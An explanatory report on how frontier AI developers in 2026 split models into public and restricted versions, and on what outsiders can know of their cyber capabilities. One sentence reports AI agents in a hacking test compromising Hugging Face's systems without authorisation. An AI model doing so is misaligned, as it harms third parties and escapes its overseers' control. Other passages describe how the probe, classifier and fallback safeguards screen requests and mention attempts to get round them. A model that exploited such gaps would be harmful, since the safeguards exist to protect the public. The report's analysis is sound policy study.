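# Public and restricted access to frontier AI models, and what outsiders can know about their capabilities

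## How access to frontier models came to be divided

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. In the years just before 2026, companies usually offered their frontier models to anyone who would pay. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced a model that would be available only to selected organisations. A week later its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a model for vetted security specialists. Both companies have continued to restrict access in this way. The public gets a version with safeguards that block or limit some tasks, while approved organisations get a less restricted version. Some models are not released outside the company that built them.

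### What a developer can share, and how

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it and retrain it, and nobody can recall the copies. A model whose weights everyone is allowed to download is called an open-weight model. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests over the internet, through a chat app or through an application programming interface (API), which connects other companies' software to the model. Divided access depends almost entirely on this second arrangement, because a developer that runs the model itself can decide request by request what to answer and for whom.

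Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with dangerous work. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Developers usually describe a model's safeguards, capabilities, tests and risks in a report called a system card.

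In computer security, a zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about, so no fix exists yet. The 2026 division in access began with these flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of them within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

A model can stand in any of five positions:

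1. Anyone can download it. Whoever runs a copy can also strip out its safeguards.
2. Anyone can use it on the developer's servers, with safeguards on. Claude Fable 5.2 is in this position.
3. Only vetted users can. They get what is here called the restricted version, usually through a trusted-access programme, a scheme that checks who a user is and what the work is for. The pilot in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) is an example.
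4. Only governments and invited testers can. This is often a short stop before a launch. In the weeks before it released Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private firms attack the model's safeguards, as it recounts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).
5. Only the developer's own staff can.

Models in the last two positions count as unreleased. Outsiders can't know how many models are in position five, because a company doesn't have to disclose that it has any.

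Access to a model can change over time. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* describes how Anthropic tested Mythos Preview internally and with a very small outside group before deciding to launch it to more than 40 organisations. One model can also be offered at two levels of access at once. In June 2026 Anthropic put the same underlying model on general sale as Fable 5 and made it available to approved users, with some safeguards lifted, as Mythos 5. It is therefore safer to describe access by version than by model.

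### Price, safeguards and the model itself

Software companies sell nearly everything in tiers, and most of those tiers have nothing to do with danger. Fable 5.2 comes with several subscription plans, and developers pay $8 per million tokens (word fragments) they send and $40 per million they receive. Paying double buys answers up to two and a half times faster, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. These options are open to anyone who can pay. The restricted version has the same starting prices, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but only approved customers can buy it.

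Price and restriction can still be hard to tell apart. Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125 once a partner had used up its free credits, so an outsider could wonder how much of its scarcity was due to caution and how much to expense. Anthropic planned to drop Fable 5 from its subscription plans two weeks after launch because it could not predict whether it had enough computing capacity, which was a form of rationing unrelated to who the customers were.

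A capability tier here means a level of usable capability offered to one audience. A developer can create one by varying the safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or by varying the model, as OpenAI did in April when it trained GPT-5.4 further to produce GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a version that refuses legitimate security work less often and has new abilities, such as working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Removing every filter from the ordinary GPT-5.4 would therefore not reproduce GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic also divided access by model that month, giving its partners a different, stronger model than the public's Claude Opus 4.6.

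When the public and restricted versions differ only in their safeguards, ordinary users can learn a good deal about the restricted version by using the public one on tasks that trigger no safeguard. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 95% of Fable sessions trigger no safeguard, and that Fable's performance in those sessions is effectively equal to that of Mythos 5. Users can learn much less from the public version when the restricted one is a different model.

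A developer can also give different groups access at different times. According to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to selected organisations, promised it to paying customers within days, and reserved the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

### Holding models back before 2026

OpenAI had tried something like this seven years earlier, with a far weaker system. In 2019 it released the language model GPT-2 in four sizes: 124 million parameters (or weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI staged the release to allow time between models to study risks and benefits as the sizes grew, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Four research organisations got to examine the full-size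 model before its release, OpenAI wrote that August.

Research by a Cornell team influenced OpenAI's decision to release the largest version of GPT-2. The team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to go ahead, and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that an independent researcher, Conor Leahy, also announced that he had replicated the model and planned to publish his copy. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI still completed its staged release,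 partly to give the field a full example of one.

GPT-2 ended up free for anyone to download. *Structured Access* (Toby Shevlane, 2022) proposed avoiding that outcome altogether. It starts from the point that a model is both information, a file that people can copy, and a tool that people can use. It argues that publishing the file is a poor way to control use, because no amount of disclosure allows only the good uses. Its example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about its offensive output. Users who found substitute code online could use the chatbot for anything, while everyone else could not use it at all. People can also pass a file on, and the developer cannot take it back if the model proves more harmful than expected.

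Shevlane proposed that developers let people use a model in limited ways without giving them a copy of it. He called this structured access, and it needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what, either in the software or through procedures such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to get around the use controls. His main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API. A less well-known example looks more like access in 2026. Google's image-analysis service could recognise the faces of certain celebrities, and Google limited which customers could use that feature. Shevlane also acknowledged the objection that structured access gives developers power, and replied that other bodies could make the access decisions or governments could regulate them.

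Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged release, access through a hosted app, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open with training data and all other components. For the levels between staged release and fully open, she added a separate choice between gated and public access. Her scale mostly measures how much of a system the developer releases, while the five positions above are defined by who may use it. Her "fully closed" level includes systems known only to a select group within the company. She plotted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that large companies had moved towards the closed end since GPT-2.

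She acknowledged that gated access has limits. A developer cannot see whether an approved user shares a screen or a password, and when Stability AI tried to stage the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. She argued that gating still creates obstacles, but leaves the company making decisions that concentrate power. Her charts place each system at a single point, according to how its developer first released it. The paired releases of 2026 don't fit on these charts because the same model was released at two levels of access on the same day.

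### The events of 2026

- 5 February: OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, with an invitation-only route to more permissive models.
- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, the defensive security programme through which partners could use it.
- 14 April: OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to the highest tiers of its programme.
- 2 June: In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so.
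- 9 June: Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for approved users.
- 12 June: The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone until it could restore access.
- 1 September: Anthropic replaced the pair with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).
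- 3 September: OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, Axios reported.
- 6 October: Anthropic reorganised access for security professionals into three tiers.
- Since then: Anthropic has released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again one underlying model in two versions.

The wait for a public version shortened quickly. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Mythos Preview, an interval that Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) found striking because Anthropic had just called all existing safeguards insufficient. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out together, and selected organisations got Astra only days before the public. By the autumn, developers were mostly withholding particular uses, above all in cybersecurity and biology, instead of whole models.

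### Esoteric capability knowledge

People who cannot use a model also know less about it. Esoteric capability knowledge is what only insiders, approved users or officials know about what the strongest models can do. These groups may know different things. A developer's staff may know about a model that nobody else has tried, while a bank with access to Mythos knows how it performs on the bank's own code, and an official may have seen a test result and little else.

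Outsiders could read quite a lot about Mythos Preview without being able to use it, because Anthropic published a system card and benchmark scores on the day it announced that the public would not get the model. It deliberately withheld other details temporarily. For many flaws that had no fix yet, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the original text but lets anyone check later that the two match. Some questions stayed open because the public could not use the model. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, a sceptical forum commenter grants that the model finds vulnerabilities but complains that nobody outside can tell whether it is good at other tasks or worth its cost for them.

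The word "esoteric" comes from the Greek for "inner", and its opposite, "exoteric", from the word for "outer". Aristotle mentioned exoteric discourses, which most scholars think were works for the general public rather than the more technical ones used inside his school, the Lyceum. In 1941 the political philosopher Leo Strauss gave the distinction a more secretive meaning. He argued that authors with unorthodox views, writing under persecution, had presented a safe teaching to most readers while hinting at another between the lines for a few.

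Michael Millerman's *Fable and Mythos* (2026) compares Anthropic's two models to Leo Strauss's account of esoteric writing. In this reading, the unfiltered model is the esoteric teaching, the classifiers supply the exoteric surface, and a person who tries to trick the model past its safeguards resembles Strauss's careful reader, who looks for gaps in the surface. (Anthropic explains the names more simply. "Fable" comes from a Latin word akin to the Greek *mythos*, and the two versions have different names because their safeguards differ.) Millerman acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Socrates chose what to say to whom, whereas the company imposes Fable's discretion from outside, and the dangers of a hacking tool are far more concrete than those of philosophy. I think secrecy is a bigger problem for the comparison, because a Straussian author hides the existence of a second teaching,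 while Anthropic lists Mythos on its website with a price.

Ludwik Fleck (1896–1961), a Polish-Jewish microbiologist who wrote about how groups come to know things, offers a less dramatic model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, he held that a group that exchanges ideas develops its own style of thinking. Once that style becomes sophisticated enough, the group splits into a small esoteric circle of specialists and a wide exoteric circle of people who are influenced by the style but do little to shape it. Physicists, for instance, form an esoteric circle, and physics teachers, engineers and interested readers form the exoteric one. The exoteric circle learns what the specialists know only from them and has to trust them, while the specialists need public opinion to justify their work.

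Much of Fleck's picture fits this case. Most people learn about Mythos from Anthropic, its partners and reporters who have talked to them, and Anthropic needs the public's confidence enough that it promised a report on Project Glasswing within 90 days. Fleck's picture also doesn't require a hidden doctrine or an intent to deceive, which suits a case where the company announces what it is withholding.

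Fleck's account does not fit access to AI models when it comes to who can enter the inner circle. In science as he describes it, anyone who meets the intellectual standards can join, and in principle anyone can repeat an experiment to check a claim. A fully trained security researcher cannot repeat a test on Mythos without approval. Fleck did describe circles that restrict entry, but he had in mind mainly religious groups, where an elite stronger than the masses judges ideas by the word of some past master. AI companies restrict entry without that kind of dogma.

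Fleck's outsiders also lack the specialists' training, whereas many researchers Anthropic has not approved would understand the withheld results at once. Such knowledge can quickly stop being esoteric through a publication, a leak or a competitor's model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that he expected other companies to release models with similar abilities within six to 18 months.

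## Deciding whether to hold a model back, and for how long

A developer that holds a model back gives up revenue and keeps a useful tool from people who would have done no harm with it. Whether the delay is worth that depends on what the model can do that available ones can't, how soon others will match it, and what defenders can do in the meantime. If a rival already sells an equally good model, or if defenders do nothing during the delay, holding the model back achieves very little. Almost all the evidence from 2026 concerns cybersecurity, where defenders at least have the obvious job of fixing software flaws before attackers find them.

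### Capability thresholds

OpenAI judges dangerous abilities against a policy called the Preparedness Framework. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that the company defines in advance and that trigger stronger safeguards. For cybersecurity, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Without human help, it can find zero-day vulnerabilities in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner did not intend.
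2. Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company decided that GPT-6 Astra had crossed this threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to write an exploit for it. Because those flaws were already public, they could have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI assembled a newer set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became known between June and August. Astra exploited these to run its own code much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. During this test, it also found and used two zero-days.

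Both tests mainly measure exploit writing, though, and the first condition also requires a model to find flaws. The expert-led tests matter more for judging that ability. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that began when the browser opened an HTML file. The attack broke out of the sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control.

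This is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous, but it covers slightly less than the condition requires. A browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, and because experts led the test, there is some doubt about how much the model would have done alone. OpenAI weighed all the results together, so its rating is more a judgement than a test score. The published V8 results are also for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, a less restricted tier for defenders, rather than the version ordinary customers get.

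A threshold like this is based on how dangerous a model is, regardless of what other models are available. A model could cross it just as a rival gave away an equally capable one, and withholding the first model would then protect hardly anyone. Crossing the threshold also doesn't oblige OpenAI to keep a model private. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, then decided its safeguards were good enough to go ahead.

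Keeping a model from the public also does nothing about one of the dangers OpenAI lists, harmful actions by the model that nobody authorised, because these can happen inside the company. Earlier in 2026, AI agents running a hacking test for OpenAI compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten security.

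### What Mythos Preview added

A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know its marginal capability, meaning what it lets people do beyond what available models and tools already allow. Anthropic thought this margin was very large for Mythos. In an unpublished blog post that *Fortune* obtained in March, it called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. At launch, Anthropic described two bugs that Mythos Preview had found, a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. The model had also turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship.

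The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. AISI had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

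A week after the announcement, the security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, published on Schneier on Security, that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". They especially wanted to know how often the model flagged harmless code. Anthropic had not reported this, though it had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time. Researchers had found that similar models which catch nearly every real bug also report plausible bugs in code that has already been fixed. If Anthropic's model does the same, skilled people still need to check its work.

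Anthropic supplied some of the missing numbers in May. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real and 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. This addresses much of the complaint, at least for findings that were reviewed.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Most of what the model flags seems to be real, but a good deal of it is less serious than the model's ratings suggest.

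Schneier and Lie also pointed out that language models work best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel. Anthropic's main examples came from that kind of software. The model may well be worse at finding flaws in medical devices, industrial controls or regional banking systems. Those systems could still be at risk, because an attacker who knows the field could supply the knowledge the model lacks, and Anthropic's first partners were mostly makers of well-known software. This is why Schneier and Lie wanted academic researchers and specialists to have access.

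AISI's results give only a partial answer. Mythos Preview at first failed a simulation focused on industrial control systems, although it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections. The version given to Glasswing partners has since finished the simulation in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

#### Could weaker models have done the same?

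The security company AISLE reported that small, cheap public models could reproduce many of Anthropic's published findings. By June, Schneier (2026) had called it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He also objected that Anthropic asked people to trust figures without releasing the details behind them.

The research group Epoch AI made the most careful attempt to settle the argument, treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on general sale two weeks after the Mythos announcement, was about three months ahead. Earlier claims that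 the two models were equal relied on results from an older, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because nobody has a good benchmark for it. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded, which were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. It is unclear how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview being better at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Organisations that suddenly spend far more on looking for bugs will find more of them, perhaps even with an older model.

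The curl project is a useful test case because its data-transfer code is among the most heavily audited in the world and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, but only one was real, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI describes AISLE's result as small models *recognising* several of the showcased flaws. Recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it in an entire operating system, as an attacker starting from nothing must. But defenders can run a cheap model over many pieces of code at once, so the result still weakens the claim that only Mythos Preview could have found these bugs. Anthropic partly conceded this in May, when it wrote that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities,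 though not the most sophisticated ones.

The margin therefore seems to have been clear in exploiting flaws but uncertain in finding them. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantages in finding flaws were mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter, although Garrity's later comparison of severity ratings is evidence against the second advantage. This pattern is a reason for caution about release, because attackers need working exploits, while defenders can fix many flaws without them. But exploits also help defenders, because writing one is a good way to confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

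In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin put the odds at 50/50, but argued that society's response should depend on the model's absolute ability and the trend, regardless of the size of the jump in capability. He is right about the response, because banks and hospitals need to patch faster whether the danger arrived with Mythos or had been building up unnoticed. The size of the jump still matters to a developer deciding whether to withhold its own model, because withholding it doesn't remove any capability that other companies already sell.

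#### Marketing and computing capacity

Some critics suspected that restricting access to Mythos served Anthropic's interests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who found it suspicious that a company would announce a powerful model nobody else could evaluate. Restricting access also saves computing capacity when a model is expensive to run, and in June Anthropic was unsure whether it had enough capacity.

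The usual reply to the claim that companies withhold models for publicity is that this is an expensive way to advertise. Fox argued in *5 Takes on Mythos* that a company that spends over $1 billion on training can't earn the money back from a model it doesn't release. This is fair but not decisive, because partners paid for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out, the wait for a public version turned out to be only nine weeks, and the publicity may well have helped later sales.

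Anthropic may have been worried about hackers, short of chips and glad of the attention all at once. Its motives don't affect how far the model got through AISI's simulated network, so independent tests are better evidence of the model's abilities than guesses about why Anthropic held it back. But outsiders had few such tests in April.

### How soon others catch up

Lead time is the period between one developer reaching a capability and others making it widely available. Most estimates measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. This gap matters a lot for misuse because developers can't enforce safeguards on a model once people have downloaded it.

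Epoch AI measures general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Estimates for cybersecurity appear in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and, later, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Anthropic's figure is a forecast about rival developers, including those that don't publish their weights.

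| Source | Date (2026) | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability of the best open-weight models against the best closed ones, average since January | 4 months, or 8 ECI points |
| Anthropic | June | Forecast of when many other companies will have models as capable as Mythos Preview | 6 to 12 months |
| AISI | July | Cybersecurity skills of two leading open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
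| Epoch AI | October | Cybersecurity index score of the best open-weight model | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability of the best open-weight model against the best public closed ones | About 3 months |

Eight ECI points is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Estimates of the gap also fluctuate with each release. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, people had been debating a gap of six to nine months until the Chinese model Kimi K3 cut it to perhaps three to five in July.

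The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. The table suggests that they do, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI found its general ability similar to that of a model from December 2025 and its cybersecurity skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general ability.

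AISI also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks that test one skill at a time, which gives the four-month gap. On AISI's long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which gives the seven-month gap. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer simulations than short tasks, but the long simulations better reflect the danger of a complete attack on a company network.

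These measurements all show how old a closed model was by the time an open-weight model equalled it, but a developer deciding whether to hold back a new model needs to know how long its own lead will last. The two can differ a lot after a sudden jump in capabilities. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI had estimated in February that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models were well above that trend. The measurements also leave out unreleased models, so the true gap between the leaders and everyone else may be longer.

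Lead time also ends earlier if the model gets out, and people outside the programme used Mythos Preview from its first day, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

#### How Anthropic's forecast fared

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. The six-month mark passed on 2 December, but the forecast can't be proved wrong until the 12 months end in June 2027.

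OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, earlier than predicted and three months after the forecast was made. In June, Epoch AI listed ExploitBench among the benchmarks that Mythos Preview had not maxed out, and Astra then got a perfect score on it. Astra's release also came about a month before the start of the six-to-18-month range that Logan Graham of Anthropic gave in April.

This is only one company, not "many", and the evidence on others is weaker. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and said it rivalled the top American models in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI measured it at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the August announcement gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced, while counting back from October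 gives March or April, when Anthropic announced it. Even on the second count, the best open-weight model was only just catching up with Mythos Preview after half a year.

So Anthropic and Graham underestimated their closest competitor, but their range looks about right for open-weight models, which anyone can download. I think the open-weight models matter more here, because OpenAI released Astra with safeguards and restricted its strongest cybersecurity abilities, so criminals did not simply get a second Mythos in September.

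The warning about safeguards looks well founded. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai at least delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to do more safety work.

Capabilities also tend to be cheaper to use by the time open-weight models have them. AISI paid roughly $85 for a full run of its network simulation with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker who can afford nearly twice as many attempts may make up for some of the difference in skill between the models.

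### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, about six weeks into Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. By October the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

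Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. In May it estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Before a maintainer can start on a flaw, someone has to reproduce it, check its severity, make sure that no fix exists and write a report. Serious flaws then took an average of two weeks to patch. Several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

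The later figures look worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws. In November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Another 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Since September the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

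The 217 fixes in the ledger are only some of those Glasswing has produced, though Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, came close to treating them as the total. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replied that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, the fix doesn't appear in the ledger. Mozilla alone has made 271 fixes, more than the whole ledger contains.

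The ledger may be incomplete even for open-source software. In September, Garrity found 202 fixes in it, while Anthropic reported 421 on its own dashboard, and he could not reconcile the two. The total number of fixes is therefore unknown, but it must be well above 217. In volunteer projects, the fixes are almost certainly a small fraction of what the model has found.

Some of the work was also wasted. By September, the ledger included 18 flaws that already had a fix when Anthropic reported them. In November, VulnCheck noted that the curl project had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner as not being vulnerabilities. Reviewing such reports leaves maintainers less time for real vulnerabilities.

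#### An illustrative calculation

How much a delay achieves depends on how fast maintainers fix flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that a restricted model has found 10,000 flaws, maintainers fix 500 a week, and attackers will get an equally good model in 17 weeks.

Flaws still open = 10,000 − (500 × 17) = 1,500

Defenders would need 20 weeks to finish, or could finish within the 17 weeks by fixing about 590 flaws a week. That modest improvement in patching would be worth as much as three more weeks of secrecy. If they patch at the original rate and the search turns up 200 new flaws a week, 4,900 will remain open after 17 weeks. Sensible maintainers would fix the worst flaws first, so those left should be less dangerous than average, but one of them may be enough for an attacker.

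A rate of 500 a week is realistic for some defenders and far too optimistic for others. Anthropic reports that companies using Claude Opus 4.7 to repair their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 700 a week. In contrast, only 15 fixes were added to Anthropic's open-source ledger in two months. At the slower pace, a few extra months of lead time would make almost no difference, and money or staff for maintainers would help far more. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since in June it planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards getting them fixed.

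A fix protects users only once they install it. Open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before the updated program reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working one-click exploits before the updates shipped. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. For Firefox users, the lead time that mattered was the few days or weeks between the fix and the update.

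#### Sixty-three days

Fable 5 reached the public 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Under the security industry's usual convention, which Anthropic follows, people who find a new flaw keep it confidential for up to 90 days so that the software's maintainers can fix it. Even flaws reported to maintainers on the day of the announcement were still within that 90-day period when Fable 5 came out. In the illustration above, 5,500 of the 10,000 flaws would still be open after nine weeks.

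This would have been reckless if Fable 5 had given everyone the full abilities of Mythos, but its safeguards block much of the dangerous work. Anthropic had always said it would release a model of this class once the safeguards were strong enough, and OpenAI applied the same test to Astra. Neither company made release depend on how many flaws defenders had fixed. The length of the wait therefore depended mostly on the safeguards, and if attackers could get around them, the defenders' head start would have ended after nine weeks.

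## Making a public and a restricted version of one model

Anthropic could release Fable 5 after nine weeks because it had found a way to sell a Mythos-class model without giving customers all of its capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 generation confirms that Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so what a customer can do depends on which requests the safeguards block.

Anthropic can lift safeguards for one subject and leave the others on. In June, it lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for its Glasswing partners. It planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic calls both versions Mythos, so a biologist and a security engineer with access to "Mythos" may not be able to do the same things with it.

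### What happens to a request

Suppose a developer asks Fable 5.1 to write an exploit for a flaw in a web server. Several safeguards apply:

1. **Refusal.** Anthropic has trained the model to decline dangerous requests, so Fable may simply say no.
2. **Probe.** A detector reads Fable's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
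3. **Classifier.** A separate language model examines the traffic that the probe passed on. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the system blocks the exchange.
4. **Notice and fallback.** If the system blocks the exchange, Fable doesn't answer. The user sees a notice, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Handing a suspicious request to Opus 4.8 gives the user no added capability, because anyone can already buy access to that model. Axios also reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk tasks. A user with an innocent question gets a weaker answer, which is better than none.

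The fallback model now depends on the subject of the request. In most Claude apps, Anthropic sends blocked cybersecurity requests from Fable 5.2 to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves. Fable's classifiers also screen for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model.

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results as well as the user's words, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, which describes a similar two-stage system on Opus 5. Any of this material can trigger a fallback, so a harmless request can fail because of a document the model opened while working on it.

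When Fable 5 launched, one of its safeguards operated without notifying users. It applied to work on developing frontier AI models, and it made Fable less effective, for example by modifying the prompt, rather than switching to another model. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), who quoted Anthropic's description of it, believed this was the first time the company had announced a silent intervention of this kind. Anthropic later replaced the safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model.

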